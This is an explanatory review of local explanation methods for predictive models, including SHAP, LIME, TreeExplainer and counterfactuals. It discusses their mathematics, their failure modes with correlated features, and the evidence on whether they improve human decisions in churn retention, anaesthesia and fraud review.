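# Local explanations as support for human decisions in customer retention, medicine and financial supervision

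## What is a local explanation, and what is it meant to add to a decision?

A local explanation explains why a predictive model gave its output for a single case, such as a customer, patient or payment. Companies, hospitals and banks use models that turn the records of a case into a risk score, and staff often have to act on that score. The more accurate models tend to combine so many decision rules that staff cannot tell from the model itself why a case received its score. Researchers have therefore built methods that work out the reason afterwards. Many of these produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature (a fact about the case that the model uses as input) a number for how far it raised or lowered the prediction.

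### Three decisions

At LinkedIn, an account director looks after five to more than sixty business customers and has to renew their contracts. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes a model that predicts the change in each customer's spending at the next renewal and scores it from −100 to 100. A low score signals a risk of churn, which means that the customer leaves or spends less. The score helps the director decide whom to call first, but not what to raise on the call. The explanation is a few sentences in a small window beside the score. In a mock-up for a customer likely to buy more, the window shows that the company hired 240 people in the past twelve months, that 113 left, and that the response rate to its recruiting messages rose from 13% to 32%. Sales staff in a focus group wanted reasons like these before acting on a score, and wanted to check them against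 what they already knew about the customer.

Decisions come faster in an operating theatre, where an anaesthetist must judge whether a patient is heading for hypoxaemia, a harmful drop in blood oxygen, and what to do before it starts. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system that estimates the risk for the next five minutes. In one example, the patient's odds are 2.4 times the normal odds. The display splits that figure into factors that multiply together: 1.9 for a high body mass index, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the gas exhaled per breath), 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else. The anaesthetist cannot change the patient's weight during the operation but can adjust the breathing. Su-In Lee, the senior author, recalled in a University of Washington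 article that anaesthetists had asked for the reasons because a bare prediction did not satisfy them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that hospitals have largely not adopted prediction models at the bedside.

The financial case is the review of suspicious card payments, which Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied with a large online merchant in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The merchant's model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. Software approves payments that score under 500 and rejects those above 617. An analyst reviews the payments in between and sees the addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's device and the history of the card. The analyst can approve the payment, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. The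 merchant loses the goods if the analyst wrongly approves a payment and may lose an honest customer if the analyst wrongly rejects one, while a second review takes time. An explanation adds a list of the facts that raised or lowered that payment's score. A loan officer reviewing a flagged application has a similar choice.

### One case or the whole model

A global explanation, by contrast, describes a whole model, for instance by ranking its features by their average effect over all cases. That ranking can be a poor guide to a single case. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021), which presents the software that writes LinkedIn's explanations, describes a hypothetical sales model in which browsing time matters most for customer A and a discount matters most for customer B. A salesperson who knew only the global ranking would approach both customers in the same way.

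*From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a local explanation with a score for the risk of death. A woman of 65 with a body mass index of 40 and a blood pressure of 180 scores 4. Her sex subtracts 2 points, and her age, body mass index and blood pressure together add 6. The method uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. When the researchers applied it to a model of 14,407 people, they found that some medical test results with little weight in the global ranking mattered enormously for a few individuals.

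### The claim of 2020

In that paper's discussion section, Lundberg and colleagues say explanations can improve human performance in customer retention, predictive medicine and the supervision of financial models. They write that support agents can predict why the customer they are calling is likely to leave, that doctors can make better-informed decisions and need not trust an algorithm blindly, and that human experts can understand why a financial model made a specific recommendation in a high-risk decision.

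These statements are about people at work, but the paper tests no human decisions in any of the three settings. The researchers ran their method on three medical datasets and compared ten explanation methods on 15 computed measures. They also checked, in 12 scenarios with simple models, whether the attributions matched the ones people thought were right. That check is the closest the paper comes to a human test, but its participants weren't making decisions about real customers or patients. The results are good evidence that the method describes a model consistently. They don't show whether an agent keeps more customers with its help, or whether a customer's own reason for leaving matches the factors behind the model's score.

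"Financial supervision" also needs care because the term covers two kinds of work. Staff inside a firm check a model's recommendations, as the fraud analyst does, and the sentence about high-risk decisions fits them best. Public authorities, such as central banks and financial regulators, supervise the banks themselves. Their officials seldom rule on a single payment or loan. They want to know whether a bank is getting into trouble or can justify its use of a model.

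### What an explanation could be for

People ask for explanations for at least four different purposes, and serving one purpose well is weak evidence that an explanation will serve another.

A local explanation is meant to help people catch wrong predictions instead of trusting the model blindly. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the hope that the explanation will not make sense when the prediction is wrong, so the person in charge will know when to be sceptical. A fraud analyst might see that a high score rests mostly on a foreign device location, notice from the card's history that the customer travels a lot, and let the payment through. This works only if the explanations for wrong predictions tend to look unconvincing to the person reading them.

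To help an anaesthetist choose an action, an explanation such as "low tidal volume" must also name something a doctor can change, and changing it must lower the patient's real risk as well as the model's score. Lundberg and colleagues attributed about 20% of Prescience's risk prediction to drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control; the rest comes from facts that the anaesthetist can take into account but not change. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which doctors and teachers could not act on some of the explanations they received.

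Lundberg and colleagues note that consumer protection laws require explanations for credit decisions, so a bank that refuses a loan may have to justify the refusal to the applicant. Yang and colleagues suggest that their software could write the reasons for people whose credit card applications are rejected. Such an explanation can be useful without changing any decision, so counting correct decisions would not measure its value. Explanations can also be useful beyond the decision at hand by teaching people about the domain. Lundberg and colleagues found, in a model of kidney disease, that a high white blood cell count raises the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen is also high. A doctor who learns such a pattern may later make better decisions about patients for whom no model is used.

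### The four conditions of a fair test

Most experiments have studied the catching of errors, or simply the accuracy of the final decision. To find out what an explanation adds there, a study needs results from four conditions:

- the person alone;
- the model alone;
- the person with the model's prediction (the prediction-only condition);
- the person with the prediction and an explanation of it.

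Suppose a person working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases, the model alone in 80, and a person who sees both the model's prediction and an explanation in 76. The six extra correct decisions over the person alone could come from the prediction, the explanation or both, so measuring the explanation's effect requires a comparison with people who see only the prediction. If they also get 76 right, the explanation added nothing. If they get 73, it added three correct decisions, and if they get 78, it led to two fewer. We need the result for the person alone to judge whether the system is worth having, and the result for the model alone to judge whether the person should be overruling it.

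Some published studies leave out the prediction-only condition. In the test of Prescience, five anaesthetists predicted hypoxaemia from replayed surgery records, unaided for some cases and with both the risk figure and its explanation for others. They did better with the help. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that this doesn't show whether the explanation helped, since the risk figure alone might have produced the whole gain. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, avoided the problem by giving fraud analysts information in three stages: the payment data, then the data with the model's score, then both with an explanation. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend making this kind of comparison routine, using a concrete task and eventually the people who do that task in practice.

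Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the comparison a formal definition. Write *x* for the features of a case, *ŷ* for the prediction and *z* for the explanation, and let *B* be the average payoff from the decisions people make with the information in brackets. The behavioural value of the explanation is then

Δ = *B*(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) − *B*(*x*, *ŷ*).

They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has *x* and *ŷ* gains nothing from *z*. The explanation method computes *z* from the features and the prediction, so *z* cannot add any information about the outcome. The ideal reasoner knows exactly how features and outcomes are related, which no doctor or analyst does. An explanation could still help a person with limited time and skill, but only by helping them use what is already in the record.

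Under this definition, both groups must see the same features. The LinkedIn window shows the director that 113 people left the customer's company. If the director did not already know this, they learn a fact about the customer, whatever weight the model put on it. If the prediction-only group never sees that fact, the study measures the value of extra data along with the value of the explanation.

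### Counting gains and mistakes

In the example, the person makes 70 correct decisions alone and 76 with the model. This gain is called augmentation. The model alone makes 80, so the pair falls short of complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this synergy and describes one experiment that achieved it. People classified bird images with 81% accuracy, the model with 73%, and the two together with 90%. According to the pooled results in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the example's pattern of 70, 80 and 76 is closer to the average than the bird experiment is.

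A pair can fall short of the model in two ways. Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The model in the example gives 80 right predictions and 20 wrong ones. If each case has only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong prediction always gives the right one, very different habits lead to the same 76:

| Right predictions rejected (underreliance) | Wrong predictions followed (overreliance) | Correct final decisions |
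|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 76 |
| 14 | 10 | 76 |
| 24 | 0 | 76 |

The person in the top row catches none of the model's errors, and the person in the bottom row catches all of them but also overturns 24 correct predictions. An explanation that made both people accept every prediction would bring each to 80, the model's score, but neither would catch any errors. To score above 80, a person has to overturn more wrong predictions than right ones.

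Researchers differ in how they count reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, ten of which used the simple definitions above. Another ten counted only the cases where the person's first judgement differed from the model's advice, because someone who had already made the same mistake as the model did not make it by relying on the model. This stricter count requires people to commit to an answer before they see the prediction, and 20 of the 22 experiments included such a step. When staff see the score from the start, as the LinkedIn directors and the fraud analysts do, there is no first judgement to compare, so only the simple count is possible.

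## How is a single prediction explained, and how can the explanation be wrong?

The usual methods for explaining a single prediction vary the model's input and record how the output changes. They differ in how they vary the input and how they summarise the results, so two methods can explain the same prediction differently even when both are calculated correctly.

### Dividing a prediction among features

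Suppose a model uses two facts, a recent price rise and an open complaint, to estimate the risk that a customer will leave. The estimate is 0.10 when neither fact is known, 0.20 with only the price rise, 0.30 with only the complaint and 0.70 with both. Together the two facts raise the estimate by 0.60, and an attribution has to divide that increase between them.

The division depends on which fact comes in first. Starting with the price rise takes the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, and the complaint then adds 0.50. Starting with the complaint takes the risk to 0.30, and the price rise then adds 0.40. Lloyd Shapley's rule, which dates from 1953, takes the average:

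| Order | Credit to price rise | Credit to complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise first | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Complaint first | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The same rule works for any number of features. Write *M* for that number and *v*(*S*) for the model's average output when only the features in the set *S* are known. For one ordering of the features, let *P* be the set that comes before feature *i*. The Shapley value of *i* is

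φ(*i*) = (1 / *M*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)],

where the sum runs over all *M*! orderings. SHAP is the family of methods that explain predictions with these values.

Lundberg and colleagues explain that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values combine three properties. Local accuracy requires the starting value and the attributions to add up to the prediction, as 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35 add up to 0.70. Despite its name, it does not require the prediction to be correct. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known. Missingness requires an attribution of zero for a feature that never changes the output.

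The factors on the Prescience display multiply, so local accuracy applies to their logarithms.

A single number per feature doesn't show how features combine. In the churn example, the price rise alone adds 0.10 and the complaint alone adds 0.20, so half of the 0.60 arises only when both are present. The Shapley values split this joint 0.30 equally, so the price rise gets 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and the complaint gets 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. An agent who sees only 0.25 and 0.35 can't tell how much depends on the combination. Lundberg and colleagues also offer SHAP interaction values, which report the joint part separately.

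### Why one ordering is not enough

A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of questions, called splits, about the case. An older shortcut, the Saabas method, follows a customer's path through the tree and credits each split with the change it makes to the average prediction. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, point out that this is a Shapley calculation with only one ordering of the features, the order in which the tree splits on them.

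If the tree splits on price first, the shortcut gives 0.10 to the price rise and 0.50 to the complaint. A tree that splits on complaints first can make the same predictions for every customer, but the shortcut then gives 0.40 to the price rise and 0.20 to the complaint, which makes the price rise the main reason for the same score.

The shortcut also violates consistency. Suppose a revised model gives 0.35 instead of 0.30 for the complaint alone and 0.75 instead of 0.70 for both facts, with the other two values unchanged. The complaint now adds more in either order, so its credit should not fall. Its Shapley value rises from 0.35 to 0.40, but its credit under the shortcut drops from 0.50 to 0.25 if the revised tree splits on complaints first.

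Lundberg and colleagues found the same bias in trees that predict a high value only when several conditions all hold. Each condition is equally necessary, yet the shortcut credits splits near the top of the tree much less than those near the bottom. The bias shrinks in models that combine many trees, because different trees split in different orders, but it doesn't disappear.

### How TreeExplainer makes exact values feasible

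Two features can be ordered in two ways, and ten in 3,628,800. Orderings that put the same features ahead of feature *i* give the same change, so a program can work through sets of features instead, using the version of the formula in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). However, *M* features still form 2 to the power *M* sets, which is about 6 × 10²³ for the 79 features of the mortality model in the previous section.

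Methods that treat the model as a black box therefore try only a sample of the sets and accept some noise in the results. In the 2019 version of their paper, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that computing low-noise values this way for their kidney disease data would take almost two days of processor time, and that the interaction values would take more than three years.

The TreeExplainer algorithm avoids sampling by using the structure of the tree. If no path has more than six splits, at most six features decide whether a case reaches a given leaf, the end point that holds a prediction. The other 73 features make no difference there. As the algorithm goes down the tree, it tracks what share of all the feature sets would lead to each leaf, with a separate tally for each size of set because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. At the leaf, it turns the tallies into credit for the features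 on the path. The Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of each tree's values, so the algorithm repeats the procedure for every tree and adds the results.

For *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and a depth of *D*, the work grows in proportion to *T* × *L* × *D*², instead of *T* × *L* × *M* × 2ᴹ. With 1,000 trees, 64 leaves, a depth of six and 79 features, that is about 2.3 million steps instead of 3 × 10³⁰. This makes it practical to compute an exact explanation for every customer or payment. The explanation is exact in the sense that the algorithm computes the formula without sampling error, but the formula still depends on how *v* is defined when a feature is unknown.

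### What the prediction is compared with

A model needs a value for every feature, so an explanation method has to substitute something for the features it treats as unknown. TreeExplainer can do this in two ways. The path-dependent version follows both branches at a split on an unknown feature and averages the results, weighted by the number of training cases that took each branch. The interventional version takes the unknown values from a set of other cases, called the background data, and averages the results over those cases. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background cases. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of the software use the interventional version by default.

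The choice of background data changes the explanation. If the background is a single customer who has had no price rise and has no complaint, the four risks in the churn example are the predictions for customers with neither fact, one of them or both, and the attributions are 0.25 and 0.35. If the background is instead a customer who has had the price rise but hasn't complained, the starting value becomes 0.20. The price rise then gets an attribution of zero, because the background customer and the customer being explained both had it, and the complaint gets 0.50. Both explanations are correct, but they make different comparisons. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows that even for a model that merely adds up its inputs, SHAP values change drastically when 100 random cases replace a background of zeros.

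*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that the background should fit the question. A retention team that wants to know why a customer looks riskier than customers who renewed should use customers who renewed as the background. If the software uses a random sample of all customers instead, the staff will get the answer to a different question, and they won't be able to tell from the list of reasons.

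Random selection of background data also makes explanations unstable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different background samples can produce different explanations for the same case and model. Using hospital records, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* that SHAP values and feature rankings varied from sample to sample, but varied less with larger samples. The most and least important features kept their ranks better than those in the middle, so the top reason on a list is likely to be more stable than the fourth or fifth.

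### Features that move together

Filling in unknown values is harder when features are correlated. Suppose a credit model uses the loan amount and ignores the monthly repayment, although the two always rise and fall together. The average risk is 0.10, and this applicant's risk is 0.30. Interventional SHAP attributes the whole difference of 0.20 to the loan amount and nothing to the repayment, which matches what the model computes. But to calculate this, it has to score applicants who could not exist, with a large loan and a tiny repayment. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such impossible combinations may lead to misleading attributions when features are highly correlated, since the explanation then depends partly on how the model scores cases unlike its training data.

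Conditional SHAP fills in unknown features only with values that are consistent with the known ones. Knowing the repayment then reveals the loan amount, so either fact alone raises the predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.30, and each is credited with 0.10 of the 0.20 increase. The explanation never uses an applicant who could not exist, but it attributes half of the increase to a feature the model ignores.

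Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* the general rule that the interventional and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. Which one to prefer depends on the purpose. A model checker needs the interventional version to find out whether a credit model uses a forbidden feature, while the conditional version is more useful to a lender who wants to know which facts carry information about the risk.

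Users can't rely on clarity to choose between explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts rated as clearest the explanations from a SHAP variant that draws every missing value separately, as if no features were related. That variant produces even more impossible cases than ordinary interventional SHAP.

### LIME: a simple model near the case

LIME takes a different route. It leaves the complex model as it is and fits a simple one that imitates it in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure in these steps:

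1. Describe the case in parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a document or the facts in a customer's record.
2. Create variations of the case by switching off parts at random, and run the complex model on each one.
3. Weight each variation by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
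4. Select a small number of features and fit a linear model to the complex model's predictions, so that errors on close variations count for more than errors on distant ones.
5. Present the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

The fit minimises the sum of π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² over the variations *z*, where *f* is the complex model, *g* is the simple one and π(*z*) is the weight of each variation.

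The churn example has four variations, with predictions of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.70. Suppose the customer's actual record has a weight of 1 and switching off each fact halves the weight. The best linear fit then gives 0.30 to the price rise and 0.40 to the complaint. As the neighbourhood narrows, the coefficients approach 0.40 and 0.50. With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.35, the same as the Shapley values. The two facts have a joint effect, so no linear model can match all four predictions, and the width of the neighbourhood determines how much each error counts in the fit.

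LIME and SHAP are closely related. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places both among 26 methods that simulate removing features, and distinguishes the methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, uses a weighted linear fit much like LIME's, with weights chosen so that the fit yields Shapley values.

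LIME has the advantage of needing only the model's predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variations. They also acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear model if the complex model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. LIME can estimate how well the linear model fits the variations, and they suggested showing users that estimate. A fraud analyst could then see when the reasons given for a payment's score come from a linear model that fits poorly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitted explanation is itself uncertain because the variations are random, and that a list of coefficients alone doesn't show this uncertainty.

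### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby case for which the model would have produced a different result, without giving any weights. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough.

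A program finds such a case by searching for new feature values *x′* that bring the prediction close to a target *y′* while staying close to the original values *x*. It minimises

λ × [*f*(*x′*) − *y′*]² + *d*(*x*, *x′*),

where *d* measures the distance between the two cases. The program raises λ step by step until the prediction is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by its typical spread in the data. This measure tends to change few features and leave the rest alone, which keeps the explanation short.

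The choice of distance measure can determine what the explanation contains. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then looked for changes to each student's data that would bring the prediction to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 3.1 and an entrance test score of 39. An ordinary squared distance gave a grade-point average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4, while the distance they recommend left the grade-point average unchanged and lowered the test score to 34. For another student, the squared distance gave a grade-point average of 8.4, far above the top of the scale.

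Counterfactuals can show what a model depends on. In the same test, the explanations for black students changed their race as well as their test score, which revealed that race affected the predictions. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that the model ignores race, because it describes only one of many changes that would alter the result.

Attributions and counterfactuals also give different information about the churn example. Suppose the company calls every customer whose predicted risk is above 0.50. Removing the complaint would lower this customer's predicted risk from 0.70 to 0.20, and removing the price rise would lower it to 0.30, so either change would take the customer off the list. An agent might wrongly expect a risk of 0.35 once the complaint is closed, by subtracting the complaint's attribution of 0.35 from 0.70. The prediction would fall further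 because closing the complaint also removes its joint effect with the price rise.

Wachter and colleagues use no causal model, so their method changes one feature as if the others could stay the same. In their diabetes example, a woman learns that her risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. This describes how the model's score depends on insulin, not what would happen if a treatment lowered her insulin.

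### Do attributions find the true drivers?

In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino tested four popular methods on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Both work in the Bank of England's model review division and published the results on the Bank's staff blog, which does not represent the Bank's official view.

The researchers built two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.20. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the weights gave the true order of importance. On each dataset, they fitted a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Partial dependence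 plots show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies, and permutation importance measures how much shuffling a feature's values reduces a model's accuracy. They repeated the whole exercise 500 times and compared the top ten features with the true order, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse.

With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for all the methods. With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three strongest true drivers dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no influence moved up. A bank usually has one dataset and one model, so its staff can't tell whether they are looking at a good run or a bad one.

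The result is a serious warning for anyone who uses attributions to learn what drives defaults or churn, but it is weaker evidence about whether a local explanation describes the model correctly. The simulation compared importance rankings with the process that generated the data, so a low agreement score doesn't show whether the mismatch comes from the model or from the explanation. Suppose the loan amount drives defaults, but the model relies on the monthly repayment, which carries almost the same information. An explanation that attributes the prediction to the repayment is then right about the model, even though it is wrong about defaults. If the model instead relies on the loan amount, the same explanation is wrong about both.

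One way to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model in a single case is to hide the features it ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. Lundberg and colleagues computed 15 measures, including some that hide features in this way, and TreeExplainer did well on those. These results don't contradict the staff simulation, because an explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead people about the world.

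The meaning of "true importance" is also less clear when features overlap. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three measures. Marginal importance is the predictive value of a feature on its own, and conditional importance is what it adds once all the others are known. Shapley importance averages what a feature adds over every order in which the features can be introduced, which divides shared information among the features that carry it. A feature that duplicates another can score high on the marginal measure, zero on the conditional one and somewhere between on the Shapley measure. Part of the disagreement in a simulation like the Bank staff's may therefore come from comparing different definitions of importance.

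Alonso Robisco and Carbo, economists at Spain's central bank, got a milder result from a similar test. They generated data resembling consumer credit records and checked whether SHAP recovered the order of importance they had built in. In their worked example, 40 features described 100,000 loans, 3% of which defaulted. Correlations averaged 0.1 across all features and 0.4 among the ten most important. The model ranked loans by risk very well, with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP ranked the most important feature first, but put the second in third place and the third in eighth. The rest of its ranking followed the true order fairly closely. Across 250 datasets, the economists judged the accuracy of SHAP and permutation importance reasonably high. They warned that the quality of the explanations varied with the data and the model, and that they had not tested very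 high correlations.

The two tests used different data, models and measures of agreement, so they don't give a single error rate for SHAP. Both showed that SHAP can rank the most important features wrongly even when the model predicts well. Both evaluated rankings over whole datasets, so neither shows how often the top reason for a single applicant is wrong.

### When methods disagree

Most people who work with explanations don't know the true answer, but they can see when two methods contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They expected the methods to give the same leading features, in the same order and with the same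 direction of effect, but not the same numbers, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing the loan and another in which it counted against refusing it.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the inputs. One dataset had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and another had 20 for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because 20 features can be ordered in more ways than seven. It was at least as strong for neural networks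 as for logistic regression, a simpler model. However, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so the amount of disagreement depends heavily on the data and on what counts as a feature.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them having failed. In the churn example, the Shapley values for the price rise and the complaint were 0.25 and 0.35, LIME gave 0.30 and 0.40 with one choice of weights, and removing each fact in turn lowered the prediction by 0.40 and 0.50. All three pairs are correct, but they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually makes no sense until someone specifies what the attribution should measure. In practice, the person reading an explanation seldom knows what it measures.

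Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. In about a third of the reasons they gave, they cited a method's theory or publication date, and in another third they said an explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met the problem at work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five described no way of resolving it.

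Choosing between explanations by intuition is especially risky when the purpose is to catch wrong predictions. An odd-looking explanation may be the one that correctly reveals a faulty model, and someone who discards it for a more plausible one loses that warning.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Some of the limits are mathematical and would remain even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the background data. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

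They asked whether a user can tell from such an attribution how the model would respond to a small change in a feature. An applicant needs to know this to decide whether to raise or lower that feature. The theorem shows that, for sufficiently flexible models, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If the question is whether the prediction would rise, the worst-case rates of correct "yes" answers and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

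A positive attribution means that the customer's value raised the prediction compared with the background, but not that a higher value would raise it further. Suppose a model predicts churn from the number of support calls alone, and its prediction is 0.70 for a customer with five calls and 0.10 on average. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.60. The predicted risk could keep rising with a sixth call, or it could peak at five calls and then fall. The attribution is the same in both cases, so the user can't tell from it which way the next call would move the prediction.

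The theorem assumes a type of model flexible enough to fit many shapes, including those made of straight-line pieces, as neural networks can. It doesn't apply to linear models, where an attribution does reveal the direction of the effect. Tree models' predictions change in steps, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but the support calls example works for them too. The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, so real models may usually behave better than the worst case.

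Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell which way to change a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another complete and linear method, were close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably. The experiments didn't include tree models, so they don't establish an error rate for TreeExplainer, but they are evidence against using SHAP values to decide how to change a prediction.

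### Remedies and their costs

Cickovic and Serafino suggest combining related features into groups, such as credit behaviour or financial stability, and reporting one attribution for each group. In the loan example, the interventional and conditional versions divide 0.20 differently between the loan amount and the repayment, but both give 0.20 to the pair. Grouping removes detail, so a loan officer learns that the size of the debt matters but not which figure to check. Someone also has to define the groups, and Cickovic and Serafino note that this can become a research task in itself when many features are correlated.

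Conditional SHAP avoids impossible cases, but it requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is difficult with many features. Software such as the shapr package implements it. Causal SHAP requires a diagram of which features influence which, and most companies don't have one. Cickovic and Serafino consider both methods too demanding and fragile for routine use.

Causal knowledge can also narrow down the orderings. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values, which admit only sets of features that fit a known causal structure. If the price rise led to the complaint, only the order with price first remains, and the credits are 0.10 and 0.50. The Saabas method gave the same credits for a tree that splits on price first, but only because of where the learning algorithm placed the split. Here the credits depend on a claim about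 how price rises lead to complaints, which the company could check.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more closely, which would spare staff from contradictory reasons. However, two methods that both handle correlated features badly can agree on a wrong explanation, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

Better documentation takes less work. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind them, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes cards to accompany explanations. For a churn score, a useful note might state that the comparison group is last year's renewing customers and that the method treats features as independent. The note would not correct any of the errors above,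 but it would help the reader understand what the attributions measure.

The most direct way to answer questions about the model's behaviour is to run it again with changed inputs. Cickovic and Serafino recommend such what-if tests, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough of them will reveal whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Finding out what the churn score would be without the complaint takes only one more prediction, but questions about many features at once require far more. In an example with ten features and a model whose output changes smoothly, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 predictions to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of predictions needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

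## Do explained churn scores help staff keep customers?

The best evidence comes from LinkedIn, where account directors worked with explained scores for half their customers and without scores for the other half. Renewals went better for the customers with scores. But the directors never saw a score without its explanation, so the test can't show how much the explanations contributed. There seems to be no published experiment that compares retention staff who see only a churn score with staff who see the same score and an explanation.

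### From attributions to sentences

LinkedIn's directors used to collect facts about each customer from several dashboards and judge by intuition who might leave. Account Prioritizer replaced this routine with a tool that uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One model scores total spending, and others predict the change in the quantity of each product. The software adjusts the scores for current spending so directors can compare large and small customers in one ranked list. Many directors compare the scores with each customer's renewal target to find, for example, big accounts at high risk.

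The focus group had wanted reasons that staff could act on and check, but the raw output of SHAP or LIME would not have helped much. Yang and colleagues show such a list for a customer with a score of 0.85, where the leading reasons are "paid_job_s4", "job_view_s4" and "hire_cntr_s3". Their software, CrystalCandle, turns the list into text in six steps:

1. SHAP, LIME or a similar method gives each feature an importance score for this customer.
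2. The software looks up which features belong together, using groups that the data scientists have defined. Job views last month and job views the month before both belong to "views per job".
3. It writes one sentence per group by filling in a template, such as "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month."
4. It ranks the sentences by the highest importance score among the features in each group.
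5. Where sentences overlap, it keeps only the top one.
6. If staff prefer paragraphs, it joins sentences on the same theme.

In one example, the sentence on views per job scores 0.6, the one on purchased job slots 0.4 and the one on viewers per job 0.3. Views and viewers measure nearly the same thing, so the software drops the sentence on viewers and shows the other two.

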